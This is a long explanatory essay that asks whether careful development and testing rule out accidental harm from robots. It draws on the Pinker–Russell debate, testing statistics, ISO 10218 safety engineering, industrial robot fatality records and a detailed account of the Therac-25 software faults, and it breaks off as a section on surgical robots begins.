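# Whether slow development and thorough testing rule out accidental danger from robots

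## The argument that robots are built slowly and tested well

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do and then moves. Factory arms, robot vacuum cleaners, surgical robots, walking humanoids and self-driving cars are all robots. Because robots move, they can hurt people, and sometimes they do so by accident, as when an arm swings into a worker or a car fails to brake. Unintended dangerous behaviour is harmful or hazardous action that neither the makers nor the users wanted, which makes it a different problem from the deliberate misuse of a robot as a weapon.

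People who worry that robots will become dangerous by accident are often told that this won't happen to robots that reach the public, because careful engineers spend years building them, test them at length and fix what goes wrong. This is a mostly fair description of good engineering. It is harder to say whether it supports the conclusion, partly because the people best known for making the argument were answering a different worry.

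### Four premises

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, gave the most compact statement in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, a 2018 extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. Leave aside the fantasies about all-powerful machines, he wrote, and artificial intelligence is like any other technology: "developed incrementally, designed to satisfy multiple conditions, tested before it is implemented", and after that "constantly tweaked for efficacy and safety". Applied to robots, the argument has four premises:

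- Development is slow.
- Engineers design with care.
- Makers test their systems before use.
- They correct faults as the faults appear.

Pinker's word is "incrementally", which means in small steps but not necessarily slowly. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) that AI had advanced much more slowly than people had predicted, "allowing time to build in checks at each stage". Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, had made a similar argument in the World Economic Forum's *No, the robots are not about to rise up* (2016). He expected human-level AI to come "slowly, over a long period of time", through steps that its makers would share in public. More recently, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a related argument in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on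 Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), where he holds that bottlenecks will spread the effects of AI over decades. But he is talking about AI in the whole economy, and a single model of robot can go on sale long before the economy has changed.

Some of the evidence that robots are developed slowly is out of date. In 2018 Pinker wrote that nobody was ready to let self-driving cars loose on city streets, but driverless taxis now carry passengers there. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander compares the doubts Pinker expressed in 2022 and 2023 about how far language models would improve with the models that followed. That dispute concerns software more than physical machines, but it suggests caution about basing a safety case on a forecast of how fast technology will develop.

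Slow development does not guarantee that much of the time goes to safety. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, includes the claim that the danger is too far off to deserve effort now. Yampolskiy replies that the safety mechanisms may take longer to develop than the machines. He has superintelligent systems in mind, but the point also applies to simpler robots. A company could spend nine years making a robot walk and only six months making it stop.

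History supports Pinker on careful engineering and the correction of faults. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his 2019 essay, gives the fuller version of his case. He reports that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits a "culture of safety": governments and engineers studied accident statistics and responded with regulations, safety devices and design changes. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, makes a similar point about robots, noting that developers have tested self-driving cars for safety far more than anyone tested the first cars.

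This argument has a weakness, because some industries take less care than others. Yampolskiy points to ordinary software, whose makers routinely require customers to accept a licence that disclaims responsibility for whether the product works. A modern robot is a machine with a large amount of software, so its development draws on the habits of both industries.

The deaths and injuries in Pinker's statistics fell over decades because engineers learned from accidents what to change. This is strong evidence that accidents become rarer as a technology matures, but poor evidence that a new machine will not have them, and if anything it is evidence that it will.

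### Malice and accident

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told readers to relax. He thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. To be evil towards people, he argued, a machine would need intentions and an understanding of human goals and behaviour, and the technology of the time offered neither. He used his own products as examples. The Roomba slows down near obstacles and turns away from them, and it has triply redundant means of detecting a stair edge, but it does not distinguish people from other obstacles. Brooks added that no one was really trying to connect such a machine to a language system like IBM's Watson, though that is no longer true.

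Brooks may be entirely right about malice, but a robot can cause an accident without intending to or understanding people. A machine that cannot tell a person from a table leg is fairly likely to bump into someone. When a Roomba does so, the person is unhurt mostly because the robot is small, low and light. A 70-kilogram machine that was equally unable to recognize people could injure someone, however many years its makers had spent developing it.

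George's article has the same gap. He discusses the story of a robot that is asked to dry up a spill and goes on to dry up the oceans, and he replies that a robot clever enough to do this would be clever enough to see why it was a bad idea. That may be true, but he also says that getting computers to act with common sense is a research problem still to be solved on the way to human-level AI. By his own account, then, the robots that people work beside in the meantime lack common sense.

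Shermer also relies on people reacting in time. He quotes Eric Schmidt, then the executive chairman of Google's parent company, who asked whether people wouldn't notice a machine takeover and switch the computers off. They might well notice something that unfolds over months. But a robot arm can reach a person's head in less than a second, and developing the arm slowly doesn't give people more time to react.

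### Rare, or ruled out

The popular form of the argument is that carefully built robots *will not* become dangerous by accident. This means that slow development and thorough testing rule accidents out, which is a stronger claim than that they make accidents rare. People tend to confuse the two claims.

The argument's better-known defenders do not claim that it rules out accidents. In 2018 Pinker declined to give any assurance that a catastrophe would never happen. Shermer quotes the roboticist Alan Winfield, who calls the risk of runaway superintelligence improbable, "while not impossible". These remarks concern the end of civilisation, and it would be strange to be more certain that a robotic forklift will never cause an accident.

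A robot that passes every test may still fail occasionally. Suppose a maker has a robot perform a risky manoeuvre *n* times and sees no failure. If the robot fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *n* = 1,000, this chance drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 0.003. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the maker can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

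So a thousand clean trials are good evidence that the robot fails less often than about once in 330 attempts. If 10,000 of these robots each perform the manoeuvre 100 times a day, they make a million attempts daily, and the test record is compatible with as many as 3,000 failures among them. A million clean trials would lower that bound to three a day, but no finite number would lower it to zero. Ruling out an accident takes something other than more testing, such as a mathematical proof about the software or a machine physically too weak to do the harm.

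The sum also flatters the tester, because it assumes that the trials resemble the use.

### Russell's reply and Pinker's answer

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, has engaged Pinker more directly than any other critic. Yet Pinker also cites him as an authority, quoting his remark that civil engineers do not speak of "building bridges that don't fall down", since to them that is simply building bridges. Pinker takes this to mean that safety is already part of what competent engineers do.

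Russell draws a different lesson in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*. He observes that advanced societies with a culture of safety still produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. His main objection is that a culture of safety, when it works, consists of people who point out how a design could fail and then find ways to prevent the failure. Citing that culture as a reason not to raise possible failures would therefore stop the work that safety depends on. This objection seems right, and it applies as much to a kitchen robot as to the superintelligent machines Russell discusses.

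In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Pinker said that of course engineers should "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything. Russell called it optimistic to expect testing to suffice for systems more powerful than human beings, when it does not suffice for ordinary software. He gave the example of Intel's Pentium processor, whose arithmetic Intel had tested on billions of cases without finding a fault that gave wrong results for some numbers. (Russell speaks of multiplication, but the famous Pentium fault, which became known in 1994, was in division.) He said the error would have been caught by formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification for every input.

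He then raised a harder problem. Software verification normally concerns what happens between a program's input and its output. Verifying a machine that acts in the world means verifying the program and the world together, which control theorists can do only for a few simple kinds of system.

Pinker did not dispute the Pentium example. He said he favoured the engineer's habit of testing and anticipating failures, but objected to scenarios of human extinction, which he thought too remote to belong to that work. He said that no existing or conceivable system has zero risk. He also argued that if, as Russell said, the world is too complicated for anyone to explore a machine's behaviour in advance, it is also too complicated for the machine to become superintelligent in the way the scenarios require.

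That is a reasonable answer to the fear of a machine that outwits humanity. But giving it means accepting that testers cannot explore everything the machine might do, and a machine does not have to be clever to crush a hand. The answer therefore does not show that testing can rule out accidents with robots. Pinker and Russell disagree less on this question than their heated exchange suggests.

### A rule to read and a behaviour to sample

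How a robot acquired its behaviour also affects how much testers can learn from testing it. For example, a small warehouse delivery robot has to stop when something is in its way.

A hand-coded system follows rules that programmers wrote and can read. Suppose an engineer writes a rule that cuts power to a robot's wheels if the laser rangefinder reports anything closer than 50 centimetres. A colleague can work out what the rule will do at every distance, including those nobody will ever test, without switching the robot on. The colleague may also notice that the rule does not cover a rangefinder that reports nothing, and add a line for that. Reviewers miss things in real programs, which have many thousands of interacting lines, but they do have code they can read.

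Another engineer collects 50,000 camera images from the warehouse and has people mark each one "stop" or "carry on". A program then adjusts the millions of numbers in a neural network, which is in effect one very large formula, until its output matches the marks. The engineer could also let the robot practise in a simulation and penalise every collision. Both methods produce a trained system, whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer adjusted using data or trial and error. Roboticists use the word "policy" for the part that turns what the robot senses into its next movement.

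This policy contains no line about 50 centimetres. An engineer can print out every number in it and still not know whether the robot will stop for a child on a scooter. Researchers have some tools for studying the inside of networks and can prove certain properties of small ones, but they mostly learn what a trained policy does by testing it in different situations. Those tests are a sample of the situations the robot could meet, so the 3/*n* arithmetic applies in full.

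Now suppose that all 50,000 images show the same pale concrete floor. Training may have produced a network that responds to dark shapes on a light background, which in this building is equivalent to responding to obstacles. The robot passes a test on 10,000 fresh images from the same warehouse. Its owner then moves it to an office with a dark carpet, where it drives into somebody in black trousers. No part has broken, and the test was conducted properly, but the conditions in use differed from those in training and testing. Researchers call this distribution shift.

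Pinker himself said that the AI systems of 2018 had a "brittle mastery" of the problems they could solve. One program captioned a photograph of an impending plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac, and a game-playing program failed when someone slightly changed the scoring. A year later, he listed an unchanging environment among the conditions for AI's successes. Systems have improved a good deal since then. Pinker offered these limits as reasons to doubt that machines would take over, but they are also reasons to worry about accidents, because homes and streets change all the time.

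Hand-coded robots suffer from distribution shift too. The first robot's laser beam passes through a glass door, so the rangefinder detects no obstacle and the robot drives into the glass, even though its rule contains no error. But anyone who reads the rule can see that it depends entirely on one distance reading and can ask what might make that reading wrong, whereas nobody has a list of what the trained policy depends on.

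The repairs also differ. For the glass door, an engineer can add an ultrasonic sensor and a second rule, and can see by reading the first rule that it is unchanged. Fixing the carpet problem means adding pictures of carpets and training the network again, which may change any of its numbers. The robot may now stop for black trousers but stop slightly less reliably for pale boxes. Engineers need a new round of trials to find out, because the old clean record was for a policy the robot no longer uses.

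## Industrial robots programmed by hand and kept behind fences

If slow development and thorough testing rule out accidents with any robot, they should do so with the factory arm. Carmakers have used robots since 1961, when a car plant installed one to take parts out of a die-casting machine (Layne 2023, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*). Programmers write the arm's movements by hand, manufacturers have had six decades to learn from accidents, and an international standard sets out what designers must check.

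A conventional robot arm stands on a fixed base and repeats one program, such as picking up a car door, swinging it round and holding it in place for welding. It generally cannot detect a person, so the factory puts a fence around it and an interlock on the gate. An interlock is a device that physically prevents a dangerous action unless set conditions hold. Opening the gate breaks a circuit and cuts power to the motors. The arm cannot start again until somebody shuts the gate and presses a reset button outside the fence. Anyone who sees danger can also stop the arm by pressing an emergency stop button.

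The switches and buttons feed a safety controller, a separate, verified system that stops the arm whatever the main controller commands. The safety controller is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. It can also make the arm harmless easily, by cutting the power and applying the brakes. The arm is then in a safe state, meaning that it cannot hurt anyone.

### From a hazard to a required reliability

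The standard for these machines is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for integrators, who combine an arm with a gripper, a fence and other machinery. The current edition dates from February 2025, and according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the EU recognised it as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026. EU regulators now presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers.

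The standard relies heavily on functional safety, the engineering discipline that makes protective functions, such as an emergency stop, work with a stated reliability.

Designers begin by listing hazards. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compare the old and new editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and explain that Part 1 now refers designers to ISO 12100, a general machinery standard, for the procedure. Designers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. They also have to deal with gravity and stored energy, because an arm holding an engine block could drop it when the power fails. In its introduction to Part 2, however, ISO (2025) concedes that it cannot list every significant hazard, since the sources of danger are often unique to one installation.

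For each hazard, the designer estimates how severe the injury would be, how often people come within reach and whether they could get out of the way. Suppose an arm could crush an operator who enters its cell once a shift, and it moves too fast to dodge. The designer would rate the injury as serious, the exposure as infrequent and escape as unlikely. These ratings require a protective function of performance level *d*, on the usual scale from *a* to *e*. If the operator went in every few minutes, the required level would be *e*.

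The 2025 edition also provides default levels. A protective stop, such as the one the gate triggers, needs level *d*. The emergency stop needs only *c*, presumably because it backs up the other safeguards and works only if somebody presses it in time. A designer who departs from the defaults must carry out and document a fuller risk assessment. Hartmann and colleagues report that the lower level *b* is enough for an arm of at most 10 kilograms that exerts no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second.

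Each letter stands for a range of probabilities. For ordinary industrial robots, KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an automation company's guide, lists a dangerous failure probability below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour as one permitted option. That is about one failure in 260 years of continuous running. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this by testing would take about 6.8 million hours, or 770 years, without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the known failure rates of switches, relays and processors. They can calculate it because a gate switch can fail in only a few ways. They also often duplicate the circuit so that one fault does not disable the stop.

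Even if every robot meets the standard, accidents would be rare but still possible, because the permitted rate of dangerous failures is above zero. At that rate, 10,000 robots running day and night would have about 39 dangerous failures of a protective function a year. Most of those failures would hurt nobody, because a failed stop matters only if someone relies on it before a technician finds the fault.

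In the last step, verification, the manufacturer must check the design and every safety function against the requirements. Part 1 has an annex of nearly 19 pages that matches each requirement to suitable methods. If a robot has no function that limits its stopping time or distance, the manufacturer must measure both at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach. Integrators then verify the whole cell. Much of this testing checks whether the arm stops and how quickly, which is separate from whether it welds a door in the right place.

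### Sharing space without contact

Fences take up room and make it awkward for people and robots to work on the same part, so some factories do without them. One substitute is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track the distance between a person and the arm, and the arm slows or stops before the gap becomes too small. The minimum distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that ISO has now largely absorbed into Part 2. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula:

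*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r

*S*ₕ is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. *S*ᵣ is how far the arm moves before it starts to brake, and *S*ₛ is its braking distance. *C* is how far part of a body can get past the sensor before the sensor detects it. The *Z* terms cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) give realistic numbers in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, a study using a UR10e arm. They assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, that the system takes 0.15 seconds to react, and that the arm then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second. They also allow a margin of 0.25 metres, which can replace the last three terms.

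Suppose the arm is moving towards the person at 1 metre per second. It needs 0.4 seconds to brake, so the person keeps walking for 0.55 seconds and covers 0.88 metres. The arm travels 0.15 metres before braking and 0.20 metres while braking. With the margin, the required distance is 1.48 metres. The same sum for three speeds gives:

| Arm speed | Braking time | Person moves | Arm moves | Margin | Required distance |
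|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 0.70 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.4 s | 0.88 m | 0.35 m | 0.25 m | 1.48 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.8 s | 1.52 m | 1.10 m | 0.25 m | 2.87 m |

In every row, the person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance, so the result depends heavily on how fast people move. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the standard values as 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a reaching hand. Using 2 instead of 1.6 raises the distance from 1.48 metres to 1.70, and somebody who runs or falls towards the arm may be faster still. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small, which halves the distance the person is expected to cover. The formula also needs a dependable stopping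 time, which a robot that has to balance may not have.

Keeping this distance can sharply reduce a robot's output. Parma and colleagues ran simulations of 15,000 seconds in which an arm worked near a moving person. With the standard form of monitoring, the arm averaged 15% of its programmed speed and completed its task 41 times. With a controller that let it swerve around the person, it completed the task 994 times but strayed a long way from its intended path. An integrator under pressure to raise output has an obvious reason to choose optimistic numbers.

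### Contact within limits

The other substitute for a fence is to let the robot touch people but limit how hard it can press or hit them. Part 2 distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand against a table, so the person cannot pull away. In transient contact, the robot pushes a body part that is free to move. Each kind of contact has limits on force, which usually matter for broad or padded surfaces, and on pressure, which matter for edges and points.

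Designers can turn a force limit into a speed limit. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the method, which treats each region of the body as a spring with stiffness *k* and a maximum permitted force *F*. At that force the spring stores energy *F*²/2*k*, and the energy of the collision must not exceed this amount. If the robot's effective mass is *m*ᵣ and the body region's is *m*ₕ, the colliding pair behaves like a single mass *μ* = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ). The highest permitted speed is then *F*/√(*μk*).

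Suppose, for illustration, that the force limit is 150 newtons, the stiffness is 50 newtons per millimetre, and the effective masses are 10 kilograms for the arm and 40 for the body region. The arm may then move at about 0.24 metres per second. If the arm's effective mass is 200 kilograms, the maximum speed falls to about 0.12 metres per second, which would be too slow for most factory work. This is one reason big arms have stayed behind fences.

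Limiting a robot's force is not enough if it carries something sharp. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments in which the German Aerospace Center fitted a lightweight KUKA arm with tools such as a screwdriver, a knife and a needle. When the researchers ran the arm into soft tissue without collision detection, the tools penetrated deeply. ISO therefore does not use the term "collaborative robot" in Part 2. An integrator can validate only the whole application, including the tool and the task.

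### The accident record

The first known robot-related death in the United States occurred in 1979, when the arm of a parts-retrieval robot struck and killed Robert Williams while he was working at a Ford casting plant in Michigan. Layne notes that the robot kept running and that nobody found his body for 30 minutes.

In 1984 a die-casting operator entered a robot's cell without shutting off the power, and the robot trapped him against a steel safety bar. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* reports that he had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

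Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), looked for such deaths in the national census of fatal workplace injuries. The census had no code for robots, so he searched its short accident descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read the matches to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017. According to the descriptions, a robot moving under its own power hit the person in 32 of these cases.

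Maintenance was under way in at least 24 of the 41 deaths (58.5%). The true share may be higher, because many of the early descriptions were brief. Descriptions mentioned maintenance in 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones, though the rise could simply reflect better record-keeping. Seventeen of the 24 descriptions specified the work, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

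The total is uncertain too. Layne thinks his keywords probably missed some deaths. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports an earlier NIOSH count of 61 for 1992 to 2015, about 50% more than Layne found, over a shorter period. In *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, an article for an industry association, Anandan (2015) cites a search of federal accident reports that found only 27 deaths between 1984 and 2013. The counts probably differ partly because the searches treated different machines as robots.

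All three counts suggest that such deaths are rare. Anandan makes this point by comparing them with the 4,585 Americans who died at work in 2013 alone. That comparison makes robots look safer than they are, because most workers never go near one. A rate per robot would be better, but Layne does not give one. He reports that annual installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017, while American deaths stayed at between seven and nine in each period of five or six years. If American factories added robots at anything like the global pace, deaths per robot fell considerably. Even so, a technician's risk depends more on hours spent inside the fence than on how many robots are in use elsewhere.

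Newer figures cover injuries more fully than deaths. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1,076 claims. Annual claims fell by 51% over the two decades, 85% of the claims involved no more than a week off work, and one was for a death. The researchers suggest that better safety standards contributed to the decline, which is plausible, but they had no comparison group and did not adjust for the number of robots or factory workers. Their total also includes back strains and falls, and the robot had no power in nearly a fifth of the claims.

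Serious injuries still happen. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identifies 77 accidents in US severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022, of which 54 involved stationary robots. The stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019.

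### What did the protecting

The people who died had usually got past the safeguards, often because their job required it. Besides the 1984 case, Layne describes a worker who was looking for tools on top of a robot when the moulding machine started its next cycle, and another who was pulling debris from an automatic forklift when it reactivated. As far as these accounts show, the machines made only the ordinary movements in their programs while someone was in the way.

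An interlock can fail to protect someone even when it works as designed. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* summarises a federal record from 2019 in which a worker went into a machine to troubleshoot a laser, closed the interlocked door, and was then struck by the arm. A door switch detects whether the door is shut, and it gives the same signal whether the worker is inside or outside.

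This pattern is limited evidence, because maintenance workers are almost the only people who enter a robot's cell and so would account for most of the deaths however the robot behaved. The Ohio claims are also inconclusive. They involve 150 caged robots and 336 uncaged ones, but the reviewers could not classify the other 590, and nobody knows how many robots of each kind the state had.

Still, separation probably provided most of the protection. If a factory removed the fence and left a heavy arm running the same well-tested program beside a walkway, the arm would eventually hit somebody while following its program correctly. Predictable behaviour also helps. A technician who can read the program knows where the arm will move next, and an engineer who knows how far it reaches can put the fence in the right place. But reach and braking distance depend mainly on the hardware, so a well-placed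 fence can protect people even when nobody can read the software.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a safety system for factory robots that use trained components. The system surrounds each part of the arm with an invisible sphere that grows as the arm speeds up, and recalculates the spheres every tenth of a second. The robot stops if a person enters one. The system added 11% to production time compared with running the robot without interruptions. The researchers had to know how quickly the arm could stop, but they did not have to predict every movement that training had produced.

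Factories can also control who comes near the machine. ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and that admit only working adults. Hartmann and colleagues write that the machines it does not cover include consumer products for the home and service robots that interact with the public.

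## Medical machines with hand-written software, the Therac-25 and surgical robots

A fence cannot protect a patient from a medical machine that has to reach the patient to work, so safety depends more on how the machine behaves. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Few people would call it a robot, but its computer read sensors, worked out settings, rotated heavy equipment and fired a beam. A programmer wrote its software by hand.

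*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and government files. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how the software was developed is incomplete.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), developed the Therac-25 slowly. It adapted software that dated back to 1972, built a prototype in 1976 and had the finished product ready in late 1982. Clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven machines and used them to treat patients from 1983, apparently without incident until the first overdose in 1985.

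The engineering was less careful than that history suggests. According to *Therac-25 software development and design*, a sidebar to the article, one person wrote the program over several years and left very little documentation. AECL seems to have tested mostly the complete machine and done minimal testing of the program's separate parts. Its quality assurance manager told users at a meeting that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant "2,700 hours of use".

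Even if all those hours passed without an overdose, the 3/*n* rule supports only the claim that overdoses happen less than about once in 900 hours. A clinic running the machine for 2,000 hours a year could have had two overdoses in that time without contradicting the test record. The real machines gave overdoses much less often than that, but they still overdosed six people.

### Eight seconds at the keyboard

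The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam into a target, and this beam was about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment. A cone-shaped filter then weakened the X-rays and evened them out. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive a concentrated beam at full strength.

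On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key several times and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also displayed a dose far below the one she had requested. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had just felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again.

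His doctors had prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads. He died five months after the treatment.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. The clinic put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

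The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. They found that it depended on how fast she edited. AECL could not reproduce the malfunction until Hager explained that the typing had to be quick.

The program ran several tasks in rapid alternation. The tasks exchanged information through shared variables, which are places in memory that more than one task can read or change. As Leveson and Turner explain, the overdose came about like this:

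1. The operator entered "x" and moved the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task recorded that data entry was complete.
2. The data-entry task loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. During those eight seconds, the program should have checked repeatedly for edits. But it checked only while a particular marker was on, and it switched the marker off after its first short delay instead of after the last magnet.
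4. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line before the eight seconds were up. The screen showed the new mode, and another task turned the turntable to the electron position.
5. The data-entry task finished with the magnets, found that data entry was complete and moved on. It still had the X-ray settings loaded.

The turntable was now set for electrons and the beam for X-rays, and the program apparently never compared the two. The beam was too strong for the instruments that measured the dose, so the display showed a low number.

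### A counter that returned to zero

AECL corrected the editing fault, but a different programming error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987. *Software Can Kill*, a course page that quotes Leveson's book *Safeware*, reports that the patient should have received a total of 86 rads. He died in April from complications of the overdose.

Before a treatment, the operator used a third turntable position, in which a mirror and a light showed where the beam would land. The machine should never have fired in this position. While waiting for the operator to finish, the program ran a setup routine several hundred times, adding one to a variable called Class3 each time. Another routine checked the turntable's position before treatment only if Class3 was not zero.

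Class3 occupied one byte of memory, which holds whole numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 therefore gave zero, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. Leveson and Turner report that the operator in Yakima pressed the "set" button exactly when Class3 had returned to zero. The machine then fired at full energy with the mirror still in the beam's path.

The chance of a button press coinciding with a zero was probably much smaller than the one in 256 that random timing would suggest, since at that rate clinics would have seen many more of these accidents. Even at one in 256, a tester would have to press the button about 770 times to have a 95% chance of catching the fault.

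Someone who knew what Class3 was for could have found the fault by reading the line that added one to it. AECL's repair was just as simple. It made the program store a fixed nonzero number in Class3 on every pass. Faults in hand-written rules can be easy to find and repair in this way, but that advantage helps only if a second person reads the rules. As late as 1987, AECL refused to show its users the code, and its quality assurance manager told them that an independent evaluation "might not be possible".

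### How the Therac-20 concealed the fault

AECL had reused some of the program from the Therac-20, an older machine it had developed with the French company CGR. The Therac-20 had the same editing fault, but nobody knew this until after the deaths in Tyler.

Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began to use it. This could happen three times a week and then stop for months. The new students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. After hearing about the Therac-25, Borger experimented and traced the blown fuses to the same programming error found in that machine, as Leveson and Turner describe.

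The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20, because independent circuits monitored the beam and kept it from turning on when something was wrong, whatever the software commanded. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these circuits and mechanical interlocks on the Therac-25, because the computer could do the checking.

Years of use without injury had shown only that the old code was safe when separate circuits could overrule it. AECL then moved the code to a machine without those circuits, where that record no longer applied. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, so software's safety record in one machine does not show that it will be safe in another.

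The Therac-25's own record was also misleading. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first serious accident. In that time the operator had learned to type faster, which made her more likely to finish an edit within eight seconds. AECL had also sped up data entry after operators complained about how long it took, by changing the program so that they could press the return key to copy values instead of retyping them.

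Ed Miller, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), pointed out that Therac-25 machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals without accident. He thought testing was unlikely to find every error that appeared only when an operator acted at a precise moment, and that designers therefore had to keep failures from becoming catastrophes. AECL's eventual repairs included a separate sensor for the turntable and a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after a single dangerous pulse.

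### A risk analysis without programming errors

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 using a fault tree. This method starts with an accident, works backwards through the failures that could cause it and combines their probabilities. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It counted computer failures only if they came from faulty components or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

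AECL estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, but the report did not justify either number.

A programming error is present in every copy of the machine from the first day, and it causes harm whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Unlike a worn gate switch, it has no known failure rate to use in a risk calculation. AECL was correct that software does not wear out, but this did not justify leaving programming errors out of its calculation.

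Another figure from AECL may have delayed the discovery of the faults. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. It could not reproduce the failure, but it redesigned the switch system and claimed that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient in Yakima developed unexplained burns that December, hospital staff doubted that the machine was responsible, partly because of this claim. AECL told them the machine could not have caused the burns. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had already recommended an independent check on the turntable, but AECL did not install one until after the later accidents.

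The argument from careful development depends on manufacturers responding to accidents. AECL did respond, but it repaired the wrong part and became more confident.

A defender of that argument could fairly object that the Therac-25 was badly engineered and is therefore weak evidence about machines whose makers follow good practice. Leveson and Turner agree that the engineering was bad, and they blame poor software practices and a design that relied on software for safety more than the individual errors. But they also say that such mistakes were fairly common elsewhere. Clinics also had no good way of knowing whether the machine they had bought was well engineered. The Tyler operator had been told in training that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

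AECL's later analysis was more cautious. According to the sidebar *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the company treated any combination of software faults as a single event and did not rely on other software to limit the damage from a software problem. The analysis found four potentially hazardous subsystems that AECL's repair plan had missed.

### Surgical robots from 2000 to 2013

Surgical robots have a much larger record. In the da Vinci system, made by Intuitive Surgical, the robot turns the hand movements of a surgeon at a console into smaller movements of instruments inside the patient. The surgeon decides where to cut, but a fault in the robot can still move an instrument or stop an operation.

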